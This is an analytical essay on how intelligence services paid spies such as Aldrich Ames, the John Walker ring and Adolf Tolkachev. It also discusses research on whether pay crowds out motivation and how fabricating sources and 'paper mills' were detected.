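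On 13 June Ames carried five to seven pounds of secret messages out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags and gave them to Chuvakhin. The messages identified more than ten of the most important Soviet sources working for the CIA and the FBI. Ames said that nobody had prompted him or promised him more money. This plays down the KGB's part, since the KGB had proposed in a May note that Chuvakhin stay on as a go-between. Ames said he went on because he wanted to get rid of the Soviets best placed to tell the CIA about him, and because he was convinced that "there was as much money as I could ever use".

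The first payment cleared Ames's debts, but accepting it was a crime he then had to hide. He therefore gave the KGB the most damaging delivery of his career for $50,000 and the expectation of more. After that, the KGB paid him between $20,000 and $50,000 at a time, first at lunches with Chuvakhin and then at meetings in Rome, where the CIA posted him from 1986 to 1989.

### Money held in Moscow

In late 1985 the KGB told Ames it would hold $2 million for him, on top of the cash. He said he had not asked for this money and that the promise "sealed his cooperation".

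The KGB's promise of a retirement fund gave it a hold over Ames similar to the one some companies have over staff who forfeit shares if they resign within five years. Each year, an employee has more to lose by leaving. In return, Ames got a fund that no American bank or tax inspector knew about. The promise may also have reassured him, since people who plan a source's retirement presumably expect him to survive until then.

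The committee summarised the KGB's May 1989 statement to Ames as about $1.8 million paid and $900,000 set aside. In the statement itself, the amount allotted exceeded the amount paid by roughly $820,000, but Ames's balance was listed as more than $1.5 million. Interest may explain part of the difference, or the KGB may have overstated the balance, as Robert Hanssen suspected the Russians of doing with his.

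Deferred money also has a weakness, since a spy can't use it for current expenses. Once Ames was back in Washington, he and his handlers mostly used dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves a package for the other. These held less cash than a handler could bring to a meeting. In June 1992 he wrote to them: "My most immediate need, as I pointed out in March, is money." He had already sold some investments, and he suggested that one drop could hold up to $100,000. In May 1993 he sent another urgent request, and a package of cash arrived four days later. These messages contradict his claim that he never asked for money again after his first approach.

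It is hard to tell how far the money held in Moscow kept Ames working. By the time the KGB promised it, he had already betrayed the most valuable sources, could not safely confess, and was collecting cash about once a month, so he might well have carried on without the promise. The best evidence that he believed in it is that he continued after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, when a more sceptical man might have written the balance off, but he was also still receiving cash. In November 1993 the Russians told him they were holding $1.9 million. The FBI arrested him less than four months later, and he spent the rest of his life in prison.

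### A house bought with cash

By May 1989, the KGB had deferred only about 30% of the money it had allotted to Ames. He received the rest in cash and spent it where his colleagues could see.

Shortly before Ames left Rome, the KGB told him that he would get another $300,000 over two meetings. CIA officials later guessed that the large payments of that period were meant to keep him spying after he went home. He returned on 20 July 1989 to live among people who knew what a CIA officer earned, and on 1 August he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia.

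Ames's salary was less than $70,000 a year. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he took home $336,164 from the CIA and spent at least $1,397,300, more than four times as much. He bought a Jaguar, two flats and a farm in Colombia, and he paid $455,000 in credit card bills. In early 1992 he traded in the Jaguar for a new one, which he later called his greatest financial indiscretion, though the house was surely a greater one.

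Ames told people the money came from Rosario's family. He also had a letter drawn up and notarised to make the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law. He expected someone at the CIA to ask him about the purchase, but said nobody ever did.

### Why the financial inquiry stalled

In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. She knew that Rosario's family was not rich, and that Ames had known about the Soviet sources lost in 1985 and 1986. *Aldrich Ames and Me* (2026), a memoir by the former CIA officer Colin Thompson, adds that she had been a guest at Ames's wedding.

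The investigator who took up the tip found no record of a mortgage on the house, and the Treasury sent him details of three large cash transactions totaling about $50,000. In January 1990 he left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source about a different suspected spy, and then to assess what East German files revealed about CIA operations. In August a defector described a CIA officer whom the KGB had supposedly recruited in the 1970s. The team spent more than a year on that lead before deciding it was unreliable.

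The CIA Inspector General found that the financial review stalled for almost a year because only one officer in the centre had the interest and ability to do it. The team was also reluctant to ask for help. It feared that financial specialists elsewhere in the CIA would not understand the culture of the clandestine service, and it was even more wary of the FBI.

The checks that the CIA did make on Ames kept producing innocent explanations. His credit union had lent him $25,000 towards his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. Security officers did not ask other banks for records because they did not know they had the legal power to. In April 1991 several colleagues told a background investigator about his spending, and one said it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy. The officer who assessed their statements saw no counterintelligence concern in them. Ames passed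 a lie detector test that month, although one of the examiners noted he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

That July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and had once donated land worth several million dollars. The team put the inquiry on hold. The family story may have been easier to accept because in 1988 the same investigator had looked into another officer who was spending far more than his salary, and the money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

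### Matching deposits to meetings

The team returned to Ames's finances in the spring of 1992. Credit card companies reported that he and Rosario were charging up to $30,000 a month, and in August a bank sent records of large deposits going back to 1985. Investigators compared the deposit dates with the dates of his meetings with Chuvakhin. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), Ames had made large cash deposits on the next business day after several of the meetings.

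The timing of Ames's deposits mattered more than their size. Cash kept arriving the day after he had lunch with a Soviet diplomat. A rich mother-in-law could explain a large bank balance, as could smuggling emeralds from Colombia, a possibility the CIA had considered, but neither would explain that pattern. Investigators could compare the dates because the meetings had official approval. Ames had stopped reporting many of them, but FBI records in Washington showed that they had continued.

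The match did not prove he was a spy, and the FBI did not open a full investigation until 1993. But the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bank records had been available in 1987 and 1988, and that only about 40 CIA employees had known about the whole range of lost cases. If investigators had checked those 40 people for sudden wealth and unreported meetings, they could have suspected Ames before he bought the house.

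Unexplained wealth is most useful as a clue when investigators already have a short list of people with access. A search for it across a whole agency would turn up many inheritances and miss a spy who saves his money. An investigator who finds some should ask when the money arrived and what else happened that week.

### The people Ames sold

One source Ames betrayed went home to Moscow on leave in August 1985 and never returned to his post in Europe. The Soviets arrested him and two other important CIA sources that year and later executed all three. The Senate committee counted ten executions in total, and the Justice Department's inspector general counted at least ten. Recent accounts give higher figures, a dozen according to CNN (2026) and about 15 according to Thompson, but neither explains the difference. Other betrayed sources went to prison. Ames admitted giving information on more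 than a hundred Soviet and East European cases.

Hanssen named three of the officers Ames had betrayed a few months after Ames did. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who fled to the Soviet Union, knew of some of the other cases, but a CIA analysis found that he had known nothing about the three sources arrested in 1985.

In court, Ames expressed sympathy for his victims, then said, "We made similar choices and suffer similar consequences." The judge gave him a life sentence. Ames died in custody on 5 January 2026, aged 84.

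Thompson's memoir, published after Ames's death, is useful mainly for its account of working beside him. Thompson heard Ames complain about money in the mid-1980s and ignored it, because officers back from cheap overseas postings often complained. He thinks money was Ames's main motive. His dates are less reliable. He writes that Ames had been selling secrets for three years by August 1985, when it had been less than four months, and he dates Ames's death a day late.

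### A business with four sellers

John Walker had invested in a South Carolina bar that was losing money. He drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet Embassy and offered a list of settings for a Navy code machine. The KGB confirmed that the list was genuine by comparing it with papers from another spy. Walker's first payment was between $1,000 and $3,000. He testified that this happened in 1968, but USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that he and two of his KGB handlers all dated it to October 1967.

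The KGB handled John Walker patiently. It planned only two dead drops a year, and after the first weeks no KGB officer met him in person for a decade. When he later offered to deliver more often, it refused. FBI Studies (2015) puts his pay at about $1 million over almost 20 years, or a little under $60,000 a year. Because deliveries were rare, each payment was large. His former wife told the FBI that he had once collected $35,000 from a single drop. Two such payments a year would total $70,000, which is close to the average, though the FBI thought the amount was too large to be credible, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022).

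A spy who sells secrets from his job loses his supply when he retires. Walker planned to leave the Navy, so he looked for a replacement and chose Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman who had talked about making one big score. The Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Had 'Larceny in His Heart,' Walker Says* reported Walker's testimony that in 1974, at a bar in San Diego, he offered Whitworth $2,000 to $4,000 a month. Walker was vague about the buyer. *Espionage Trial Focuses On Whitworth's Intent* (Marcus, 1986) reported that he suggested organised crime, a military publisher or an ally such as Israel.

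After Walker retired in 1976, he also recruited his brother Arthur, who owed him money, and his son Michael. He tried and failed to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army. Except for John Walker's total, the pay figures below come from *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official history of American counterintelligence.

| Member | Link to John Walker | Began | Pay | What he supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
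| John Walker | – | 1967 or 1968 | about $1 million | Code settings and messages, then other people's material |
| Jerry Whitworth | Friend | 1975 | at least $332,000 | 25 to 50 rolls of film at each meeting |
| Arthur Walker | Brother | 1981 | $12,000 | Two documents on ship repairs and breakdowns |
| Michael Walker | Son | 1983 | $1,000 | More than 1,500 documents |

It is unclear whether the $1 million includes the money that Walker passed on to the others. His payments to them had little to do with the value of their material. Arthur earned $6,000 a document for repair information, while Michael got less than a dollar each for papers that included material on the control of nuclear weapons. Michael accepted so little because he also wanted to please his father.

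The KGB disliked Walker's expansion of the ring and had warned him from the start to tell his family nothing. In Casablanca in 1977, a KGB officer criticised him for recruiting Whitworth, and Walker promised not to recruit anyone else. He broke the promise when Whitworth began to lose interest. The KGB depended on Walker for everything it knew about his sub-agents, and he could keep getting paid only by finding new ones.

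### Whitworth wavers

Whitworth's pay rose from $2,000 a month to $4,000 and then $6,000, but the raises didn't make him dependable. After a visit by Navy investigators frightened him in 1980, he deliberately spoiled a batch of film, hoping the KGB would pay for the same material twice. He also kept changing his career plans. Walker testified that he warned Whitworth this could "foul up the money flow" and even get them both killed.

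In October 1983 Whitworth left the Navy, taking a foot-high stack of documents so he could keep selling. In May 1984 he began writing anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco, signed "RUS", offering to expose a spy ring in return for immunity. He said he had been involved for several years before he learned the buyer was the Soviet Union, and that he had felt remorse ever since.

The FBI answered through personal advertisements in the Los Angeles Times and proposed a meeting in Mexico. According to *Spy Ring* (Blum, 1986), Whitworth replied in August that coming forward was difficult because nobody was likely to find out about his past if he kept quiet. The FBI could not trace him.

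Whitworth's remorse did not stop him from enjoying the money. In May 1985 he recorded a tape advising a friend to spend in cash and not tell the tax authorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Spy Trial Focuses In on Money* reported that tax investigators later calculated that he and his wife had spent at least $138,465 more than they legitimately earned between 1979 and 1984. He bought a sports car, opera boxes and a $954 cockatoo. Over those six years he earned $105,342 from the Navy and kept all but $4,355 of it in savings accounts. To live so well without touching his salary, he must have had another income, but nobody compared the figures until after his arrest, when they helped to convict him.

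### The former wife's report

Barbara Walker found a bag of classified documents within a year of her husband's first sale. He admitted what he was doing and took her along to a dead drop, apparently to make her an accomplice. Then he told the KGB she knew nothing. The truth might have ended the payments, so he had reason to lie, and the KGB could not manage a risk he hid from it.

Walker had started spying partly because he thought more money would save his marriage. The couple divorced in 1976. By the summer of 1984, his ex-wife was working on a shop's loading dock on Cape Cod, while he owned a plane and a houseboat. She went to his office and demanded $10,000, threatening to tell everything. He talked her out of it by reminding her of their children. Paying her might have kept her quiet for a while, but she could have come back for more.

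Walker's ex-wife, Barbara, called the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she drank a large glass of vodka and would not say why she had waited so long. He decided her story probably came from alcohol and resentment, and his office filed the report. A month later a supervisor noticed it during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk, where Walker lived. Investigators there interviewed his daughter Laura, who described his attempt to recruit her, and they tapped his phones. On 20 May 1985 the FBI arrested him after he left 127 classified documents at a drop.

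Barbara Walker was a poor witness because she drank and hated the man she accused, but she was telling the truth. Her account of the dead drops matched KGB methods, and the FBI could have checked this from the start. The KGB also misjudged her. According to *Decade of the Spy*, it did not believe she had turned him in and suspected that one of its own officers had been compromised.

### What the KGB got for its money

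Ames may have received about $2.5 million in less than nine years, or some $280,000 a year. That is nearly five times Walker's average, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. Boris Solomatin, the KGB station chief who took Walker on, thought Walker was still more useful in one respect. Ames's information let the KGB identify traitors, which Solomatin called "a one-time event", whereas Walker's helped the Soviets understand over many years how the American military thought. Solomatin had reason to favour his own recruit, and Ames went on naming sources for years. But the timing of Ames's pay supports Solomatin's view to some extent. The KGB got Ames's best material in the first two months and paid him most of the money afterwards. By 1992 he was working on drug trafficking and complaining about his lack of access.

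Pay kept both men supplying secrets, but it did not make them careful. Ames lent his boss a laptop full of secret files so that the boss could play games on it. Walker recruited relatives against the KGB's orders. The KGB had leverage over both men and could have used it by paying Ames less in cash or by making Walker's pay depend on keeping his ring small.

The KGB protected Walker by telling only a handful of officials about him and, according to Solomatin, by sharing little of his intelligence with North Vietnam, and only in general terms. The Americans could not see that the Soviets were reading their messages, and the Navy never noticed that Walker had forged the renewal of his own security clearance. With Ames, the KGB arrested the people he named so quickly that the CIA knew by the end of 1985 that something was badly wrong. His handlers told him they regretted the danger this put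 him in, but said the political leadership had felt it had little choice. The KGB then spent years trying to mislead the CIA about the cause, at one point using an officer who posed as an informant.

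## Paying sources who want respect more than money

Ames and Walker would probably not have spied without pay. Other sources would spy unpaid but still bargain hard over money, because a large payment shows them that the service values their secrets and takes them seriously. The best-documented case is Adolf Tolkachev, a Moscow radar engineer who gave the CIA Soviet military research until his arrest in 1985. Royden (2003) reconstructed the case from CIA operational files in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*. Royden, who was a senior counterintelligence officer at the agency, plainly admires Tolkachev, but he also reports the demands and purchases that make Tolkachev look less selfless.

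### Why Tolkachev spied

Tolkachev made seven approaches over fourteen months before a CIA officer spoke to him by phone in March 1978. The agency feared he was a dangle, someone one service sends for another to recruit. At their first meeting, on New Year's Day 1979, he told his handler, John Guilsher, that he was "a dissident at heart". The Soviet authorities had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp. Tolkachev had thought of posting protest leaflets, but decided a man with a top secret clearance could do more damage in other ways.

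Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who spied for the CIA, had no obvious need for money. He earned about 350 rubles a month, almost three times the average Soviet salary, and his wife earned about as much. He wrote that no sum would have led him to contact the Chinese Embassy. But he also said he was not purely an altruist, and that pay meant more to him as an "evaluation of the significance and the importance of my work" than as money.

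### From six figures to six zeroes

In April 1979 Tolkachev proposed to deliver his material in seven stages over twelve years, with a payment after each. He felt the CIA had underpaid him for his long effort to win its trust. He mentioned a sum "in six figures", to match what the Americans had supposedly given Viktor Belenko, a pilot who flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976.

The CIA's director approved paying Tolkachev rubles worth almost $100,000. Tolkachev replied in October that he had meant "six zeroes". He had heard on the radio that Belenko's defection would cost the Soviets $3 billion in new equipment for the MiG-25. Since he was giving the Americans the details of that equipment, he thought several million dollars was reasonable.

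In December he backed down and accepted a little over 100,000 rubles, nearly 24 years' pay at his institute. He admitted that his demands had been unrealistic and said he had made them to be sure of proper recognition. He added that he didn't need the money, would store it, and wanted none at the next meeting.

The two sides agreed on terms in May 1980. For 1979, the CIA would pay him the same salary as the US president, which was $200,000 at the time, and it would pay more for each later year that he stayed in place and kept producing intelligence. It would hold most of the money at 8.75% interest until he and his family escaped to the United States, though he could draw on it earlier. Being paid as much as the president was a compliment he could enjoy in Moscow, even without having the cash there.

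### Money he could hardly spend

Tolkachev soon weakened this arrangement by asking for the interest in rubles every year. In November 1981 the CIA gave him rubles worth more than $40,000. Three months later he complained that he should have received over four times as many rubles at the black-market exchange rate, which he considered the real one.

CIA officials agreed that his information was worth his rate and promised to pay it from the following year. According to *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015), the US Air Force had estimated in 1980 that he had already saved it $2 billion in research and development. The officials worried that someone would notice the money, so they searched antique shops in seven cities for old Russian gold jewellery, which he could say his mother had left him. He also wanted a reserve for bribing any colleague who caught him with secret papers, but the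 CIA rejected the idea.

In April 1983, a security investigation at his institute convinced Tolkachev that he was about to be arrested. By his own account, he drove to his dacha, a country house, and burned everything that would burn, including the money. The CIA learned from this account that he had bought a dacha, although he had said in 1979 that neither he nor his wife wanted one. He had also bought a car. Royden concludes that Tolkachev wanted to enjoy his earnings to some degree, but finds no sign that the purchases gave him away. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer, almost certainly betrayed him.

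Soviet leaders believed that he had far more cash. A transcript published by the National Security Archive (2016) shows Mikhail Gorbachev telling a Politburo meeting in September 1986 that Tolkachev "was caught with two million rubles". According to Royden, the CIA gave him only a little over 200,000 rubles after the fire. Gorbachev may have had the wrong figure, or Tolkachev may have burned less than he claimed. The transcript is more useful as evidence against the argument by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, that the whole case was a KGB hoax. The head of the KGB told the Politburo privately that Tolkachev had given away very important military secrets and had been executed the day before.

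### What the bargaining told his handlers

Tolkachev kept working whether or not he was satisfied with his pay. In October and December 1979, with the amount still unsettled, he delivered more than 150 rolls of film, helped by a better camera. When his institute tightened its rules in late 1982, CIA headquarters wanted him to stop for several months on full salary, but he still delivered more than two dozen rolls in March and April. Someone working mainly for money would more likely have accepted the paid break.

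He also kept working after he had lost most hope of using his savings. In April 1983 he refused to look at an escape plan, because his wife and son did not want to leave the country for good and he would not go without them. His account held more than a million dollars by the end of that year, and he turned down another plan in 1984.

After the fire, he asked the CIA to replace his cameras. Royden doesn't mention him asking for the money to be replaced, but he may not have needed to, since the CIA brought him more than 100,000 rubles anyway. At their last meeting, in January 1985, he immediately asked whether his handler had brought the larger camera he wanted. The CIA had refused it because he would have taken documents home to photograph. His handlers had to restrain him much more often than they had to encourage him. A source who wants recognition for his work may well take extra risks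 to earn it.

Gifts also mattered to Tolkachev. He asked for rock music, headphones and drawing pens for his son Oleg, who was studying architecture, and for razor blades for himself because Soviet ones were unpleasant to use. Royden ranks Oleg's needs high among Tolkachev's reasons for continuing to work with the CIA. The gifts were inexpensive but took effort to find, which showed concern for the family in a way that more rubles could not. They were also somewhat risky, since Tolkachev had to explain them to a son who knew nothing about the CIA.

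### Sources who turned money down

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in Copenhagen, set three conditions when he agreed to work for MI6 in 1974. He would not harm his colleagues at the KGB station, nobody was to record or photograph him secretly, and he wanted no money. Berdy (2019) writes in *The Tale of 'The Spy and the Traitor'*, a review of Ben Macintyre's book on the case, that all three conditions were eventually broken, so he presumably accepted some money later. But KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre, wrote in an obituary that money held little interest for him.

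MI6 showed its regard for Gordievsky in other ways. At his request it drew up a plan to get him out of Moscow, and for years it kept people watching for his signal. The plan saved his life, so it was probably worth more to him than any salary. MI6 also gave him genuine but fairly harmless information to impress his superiors, and got KGB officers senior to him in London expelled. In 2007 the Queen awarded him an honour for services to British security.

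Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff, began working with American intelligence in the early 1970s and passed on the Warsaw Pact's strategic plans, according to Instytut Pamięci Narodowej's *Płk Ryszard Kukliński*. *Hero or Traitor?* (2023), from the travel publisher In Your Pocket, reports that the Americans paid him nothing, but a travel article is thin evidence for a claim about secret payments. The CIA did give him one large benefit by bringing him and his family to the United States when he was in danger. Many Poles still consider him a traitor, so refusing pay did not settle the argument about his motives.

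### Can pay drive out a better motive?

Some psychologists and economists argue that paying people for something they would do anyway can weaken their own reasons for doing it. They call this motivation crowding out. If it applies to spying, paying someone who spies out of conviction could make him a worse source.

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested how small rewards affect performance. They gave 160 students in Haifa, in four groups of 40, a 50-question test similar to an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for attending. One group got nothing more, and the others got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In a second experiment, 90 pairs of teenagers collected money for charity and earned nothing, 1% or 10% of what they raised.

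| | No reward | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel) | 34.7 (1 shekel), 34.1 (3 shekels) |
| Collection: average shekels per pair | 239 | 154 (1%) | 219 (10%) |

People who earned a tiny reward did worse than people who earned none. The evidence is fairly weak, because gaps this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time in the test and 10% in the collection if the small reward made no difference. Much of the gap came from people who hardly tried. In the test, 11 of the 40 students on the smallest reward got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of the 40 who had no reward.

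Differences between individual students also mattered more than pay. Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the test scores in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*. Scores ranged from 16 to 50 within each of the two best-paid groups, but the largest difference between any two groups' median scores was 13.

The most useful result for a handler may be that most people predicted the effect wrongly. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for every correct answer a partner gave, and let them choose whether to give the partner a tenth of each shekel. Forty-six chose to pay, although the experiment's averages suggest this would have lowered both their partner's score and their own earnings.

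In a second study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) examined penalties at ten Haifa day-care centres over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (under $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. In the four weeks after the fine ended, the average was almost 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

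Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and that they learned from the fine that nothing worse would follow. The result may not generalize. When researchers later described the same situation to people in an online survey, the respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. The respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, but the survey also found little evidence that fines crowd out people's better motives.

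### How far this carries over to spying

A spy who finds his pay insulting has more to consider than a student who coasts for 45 minutes after losing interest in a test, because spying takes years of effort and he could be executed for it. He may also hate the regime enough to continue anyway, as Tolkachev did.

The experiments are better evidence about piece rates than about salaries. Even the "unpaid" students received 60 shekels for attending, which resembles a small retainer. Gneezy and Rustichini also review older psychology experiments in which rewards tied to results weakened people's motivation, while fixed pay did not and praise strengthened it. These findings give some support to the CIA's decision to offer Tolkachev an annual salary instead of the staged payments he had proposed.

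The idea of an insulting sum applies better here. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that a sum can be insulting if it is small relative to what is at stake, even if it is not small in itself. Before December 1979 Tolkachev had received a few thousand rubles, which was many months' salary but very little compared with what he thought Belenko got. He was angry, as the theory predicts, but he did not reduce his effort.

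Paying too much may also be dangerous. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, expected payment to be more likely to crowd out motivation in people who start with strong motives, as committed believers do. Tolkachev's presidential salary apparently didn't weaken his motivation, but he is one case, and nobody knows how he would have worked without it.

The day-care result applies most directly to a handler who docks pay for missed meetings. The source may conclude that he can miss a meeting whenever he is willing to pay for it, and may still think so after the handler drops the penalty.

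### Respect or greed?

Continuing to work for no extra pay is probably the best sign that a source wants respect, because the work is hard and risky. Tolkachev kept delivering when he could have rested on full salary. But a source can have other reasons to work without extra pay. Ames handed over his most valuable secrets without a promised price, partly to protect himself.

The comparisons a source makes when discussing his price also help show whether he wants respect more than money. Tolkachev talked about Belenko's reward and the value of his own information, whereas Ames first asked for roughly the amount he owed. These comparisons can mislead, since any good bargainer will mention what others got.

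If a source drops a demand once the service shows its appreciation, his motive looks more like hurt pride than greed. Tolkachev dropped his claim to millions after one large payment. A greedy source may also open high and settle for less, so the handler should watch whether the demands return. Tolkachev later made new demands over interest and exchange rates, and a handler who saw only those messages would have taken him for a mercenary.

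Unspent money is weak evidence that a source cares more about respect than pay, because the source may be unable to spend it safely. Robert Hanssen had trouble doing so, and a Soviet engineer would have had even more. Small personal requests can suggest that a source wants to feel looked after, but gifts may just be another form of payment, like Gregg Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas. Even refusing money doesn't prove sincerity, because a hostile service could tell a dangle to refuse it in order to seem sincere.

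## Catching paid sources who invent their reports

A source may make up reports if they are harder to check than Tolkachev's technical documents. Intelligence officers call a source who does this a fabricator.

### When inventing pays

A simple model shows how pay can tempt a source to lie. He earns a fee, *f*, for each report. Getting a true report costs him *c*, which covers his time, his expenses and the risk of arrest, while inventing one costs him almost nothing. If he invents a report, the buyer catches him with probability *q*, and he then loses the fee and *V*, the income he expected from later reports.

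An honest report is worth *f* − *c* + *V* to him. An invented one is worth (1 − *q*)(*f* + *V*) on average, because he keeps the money only if nobody catches him. Inventing therefore pays when

*q* < *c* / (*f* + *V*)

Suppose a source earns $1,000 for a report, spends $600 to get a true one, and expects $5,000 in future income. If he would lose both the fee and the future income when caught, he does better by inventing the report whenever the risk of being caught is below 10% (600 ÷ 6,000). At exactly 10%, both choices are worth $5,400 to him.

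The result changes if he can't get a true report at all.

| The source's position | Inventing pays if *q* is below | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| He can get true reports | *c* / (*f* + *V*) | 10% |
| He has run out of material, but the buyer would keep him on if he said so | *f* / (*f* + *V*) | 17% |
| He never had access | 1 | 100% |

A source with no access has no honest income to protect, so the threat of losing *V* doesn't deter him. He will invent reports unless he is certain to be caught or fears something worse than losing the job, such as prison. A source who has run out of material is in the same position if he expects his handler to drop him for admitting it. A retainer helps in that case only if the handler actually tolerates months with nothing to report.

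Higher pay gives a source with access more reason to stay honest. Doubling the future income in the example to $10,000 lowers the first threshold to about 5%. But higher pay also attracts people without access, and a buyer who can't tell the two groups apart may end up with more invented reports.

*V* also depends on how easily the source can find another buyer. If he can replace a lost buyer immediately, *V* is close to zero and the threshold rises to 60%. Sources in Europe after the Second World War could easily find another buyer.

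### The paper mills

In the late 1940s, Western intelligence services badly wanted news from behind the Iron Curtain but had few ways to get it. Groups of exiles and former Axis intelligence officers offered to supply it. Some of these groups were paper mills, which invented intelligence in quantity and often sold it to several buyers. The Association of Hungarian Veterans, a group of exiled soldiers, became a paper mill after it lost most of its good sources. Communist security services had also penetrated it. When the Americans cut off such groups in the mid-1950s, they took over the remaining good sources, so the groups' reports had never been entirely false.

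A memo from the CIA's Vienna base (CIA, 1953) describes an expensive operation that Josef Urban, a veteran of Nazi intelligence, and a senior Austrian police official worked on for the US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps. Between 1947 and 1949, it produced vast quantities of fabricated information on Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Austrian Communist Party. Urban had also helped to found a Nazi underground movement. When the British and Americans prosecuted its leaders, the police official saved him from execution for treason by suppressing the evidence against him. Wilhelm Höttl, Urban's wartime superior, also made a very good living selling fabrications to the Army.

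One of Urban's associates supplied information about a nonexistent communist "general staff". He attributed the information to a secretary in the office of a real communist official in Vienna. A buyer who checked would have found that the official existed and might well have a secretary.

By 1953 Urban was selling to MI6 and to the Gehlen Organization, a German intelligence service that the CIA sponsored. Some of his material was also reaching the French through another group. A British contact told the CIA that Urban supplied MI6 with gossip and with waste paper collected from Soviet installations in Austria, and that MI6 was interested only in the paper. The memo's word for the paper is "garbage", apparently meant literally.

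Selling one story to several services makes it look better supported than it is. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a report of it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 67%, two independent reports raise it to 80%, and three raise it to 89%. If the same source wrote all three, the probability should stay at 67%. But each service hides its sources from the others, so an analyst may not know that three reports from three friendly services share an author.

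In late 1949 and early 1950, the CIA received reports through journalists, the police and the Army that some central office was manufacturing false information about communism. The memo's author found even these warnings about paper mills hard to trace to their sources, and said only that together they gave an impression that such an office existed.

In Vienna on 16 March 1953, a CIA officer proposed to a British contact that Urban's customers "gang up" on him. They would demand full details of his operations and jointly pay a single price, and each would receive everything he produced. This would have stopped him from collecting several fees for one story and shown the buyers what they had in common. The British contact liked the idea and agreed to refer it to his covert colleagues. But the plan required officers of up to five nationalities to reveal themselves to one another, and the CIA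 had no local contact with the French. Urban was able to sell to all of them partly because meeting was so awkward for them.

American intelligence agencies also tried to coordinate among themselves. *Interagency Source Registry* (1957) collects five years of papers on the problem from the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which brought together the agencies' heads. In July 1952 the committee made the CIA a clearing house for information about paper mills and fabricators. It also adopted a form for describing a source, including how and from whom he got his information, what motivated him, and how much he earned per report, week or month. A handler who filled it in honestly would have had most of what he needed to apply the model above.

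### Scattolini's Vatican

Virgilio Scattolini was a journalist in Rome who had written two pornographic novels before he turned to religion. HistoryNet recounts that a poem in praise of the pope won him a job at the Vatican newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, which fired him when the editor learned about the novels. Scattolini then used the paper's daily schedule of papal audiences to invent conversations between the pope and his more important visitors, which he sold to information brokers.

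Scattolini had sold invented Vatican news to press agencies before the war, and when the Americans arrived in June 1944 he began writing about subjects that interested Washington. By January 1945 the OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor, was receiving a dozen or more of his reports a month. They described a new Japanese battleship, falling morale among Japanese workers, and Tokyo's interest in having the Vatican mediate an end to the war. According to HistoryNet, he earned more than $1,000 a month at his peak, or roughly $80 a report.

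The OSS bought the reports through middlemen. One, code-named *Vessel*, supplied its intelligence branch, and another, Filippo Setaccioli, code-named *Dusty*, supplied its counterespionage branch. According to *ARTIFICE*, a history of counterespionage in wartime Italy under the OSS officer James Angleton, Angleton quickly found the overlap when he showed his first reports from Setaccioli to the intelligence branch, which had been receiving almost identical ones. He proposed to keep only Setaccioli and to deal directly with Scattolini, but the head of the intelligence branch refused. The Vessel reports were going to President Roosevelt, who read each one carefully, according to his secretary, and the branch suspected that Angleton wanted to take them over. The OSS therefore knowingly paid two middlemen for the same material from January to August 1945.

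Some of the reports should have raised suspicion immediately. According to one, Vatican officials were planning a secret airstrip in the papal gardens. The site was a hillside less than a hundred yards long, surrounded by tall buildings, including St Peter's Basilica.

Scattolini made his worst mistake in mid-February 1945, when he reported an invented meeting between Myron Taylor, Roosevelt's representative at the Vatican, and Harada Ken, the Japanese representative there. The State Department asked Taylor, who said that he had never met Harada. The OSS sharply restricted the Vessel reports, but Roosevelt and others kept receiving the ones about the Far East. *ARTIFICE* finds no apparent reason for trusting the reports on Japan but not those on Europe. A likely explanation is that the United States had no representative in Tokyo who could contradict what Scattolini wrote about Japan.

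In the model, a source who is caught loses his future income, but Scattolini kept his. Angleton went on buying through Setaccioli after the OSS dismissed Vessel in the summer of 1945. HistoryNet says the Americans kept paying $500 a month because they suspected a foreign intelligence plot and hoped to unravel it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Angleton rated the reports highly and shared them with the American embassy as political intelligence. He believed them even though he had seen the danger of using several middlemen.

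A later CIA review concluded that the reports had been "informing, misinforming and thoroughly confusing" analysts of Vatican policy. HistoryNet leaves out the word "informing" and calls everything Scattolini supplied pure invention. The reviewers seem to have thought some of his material was right, as one would expect from a well-read journalist guessing about people whose appointments he could look up.

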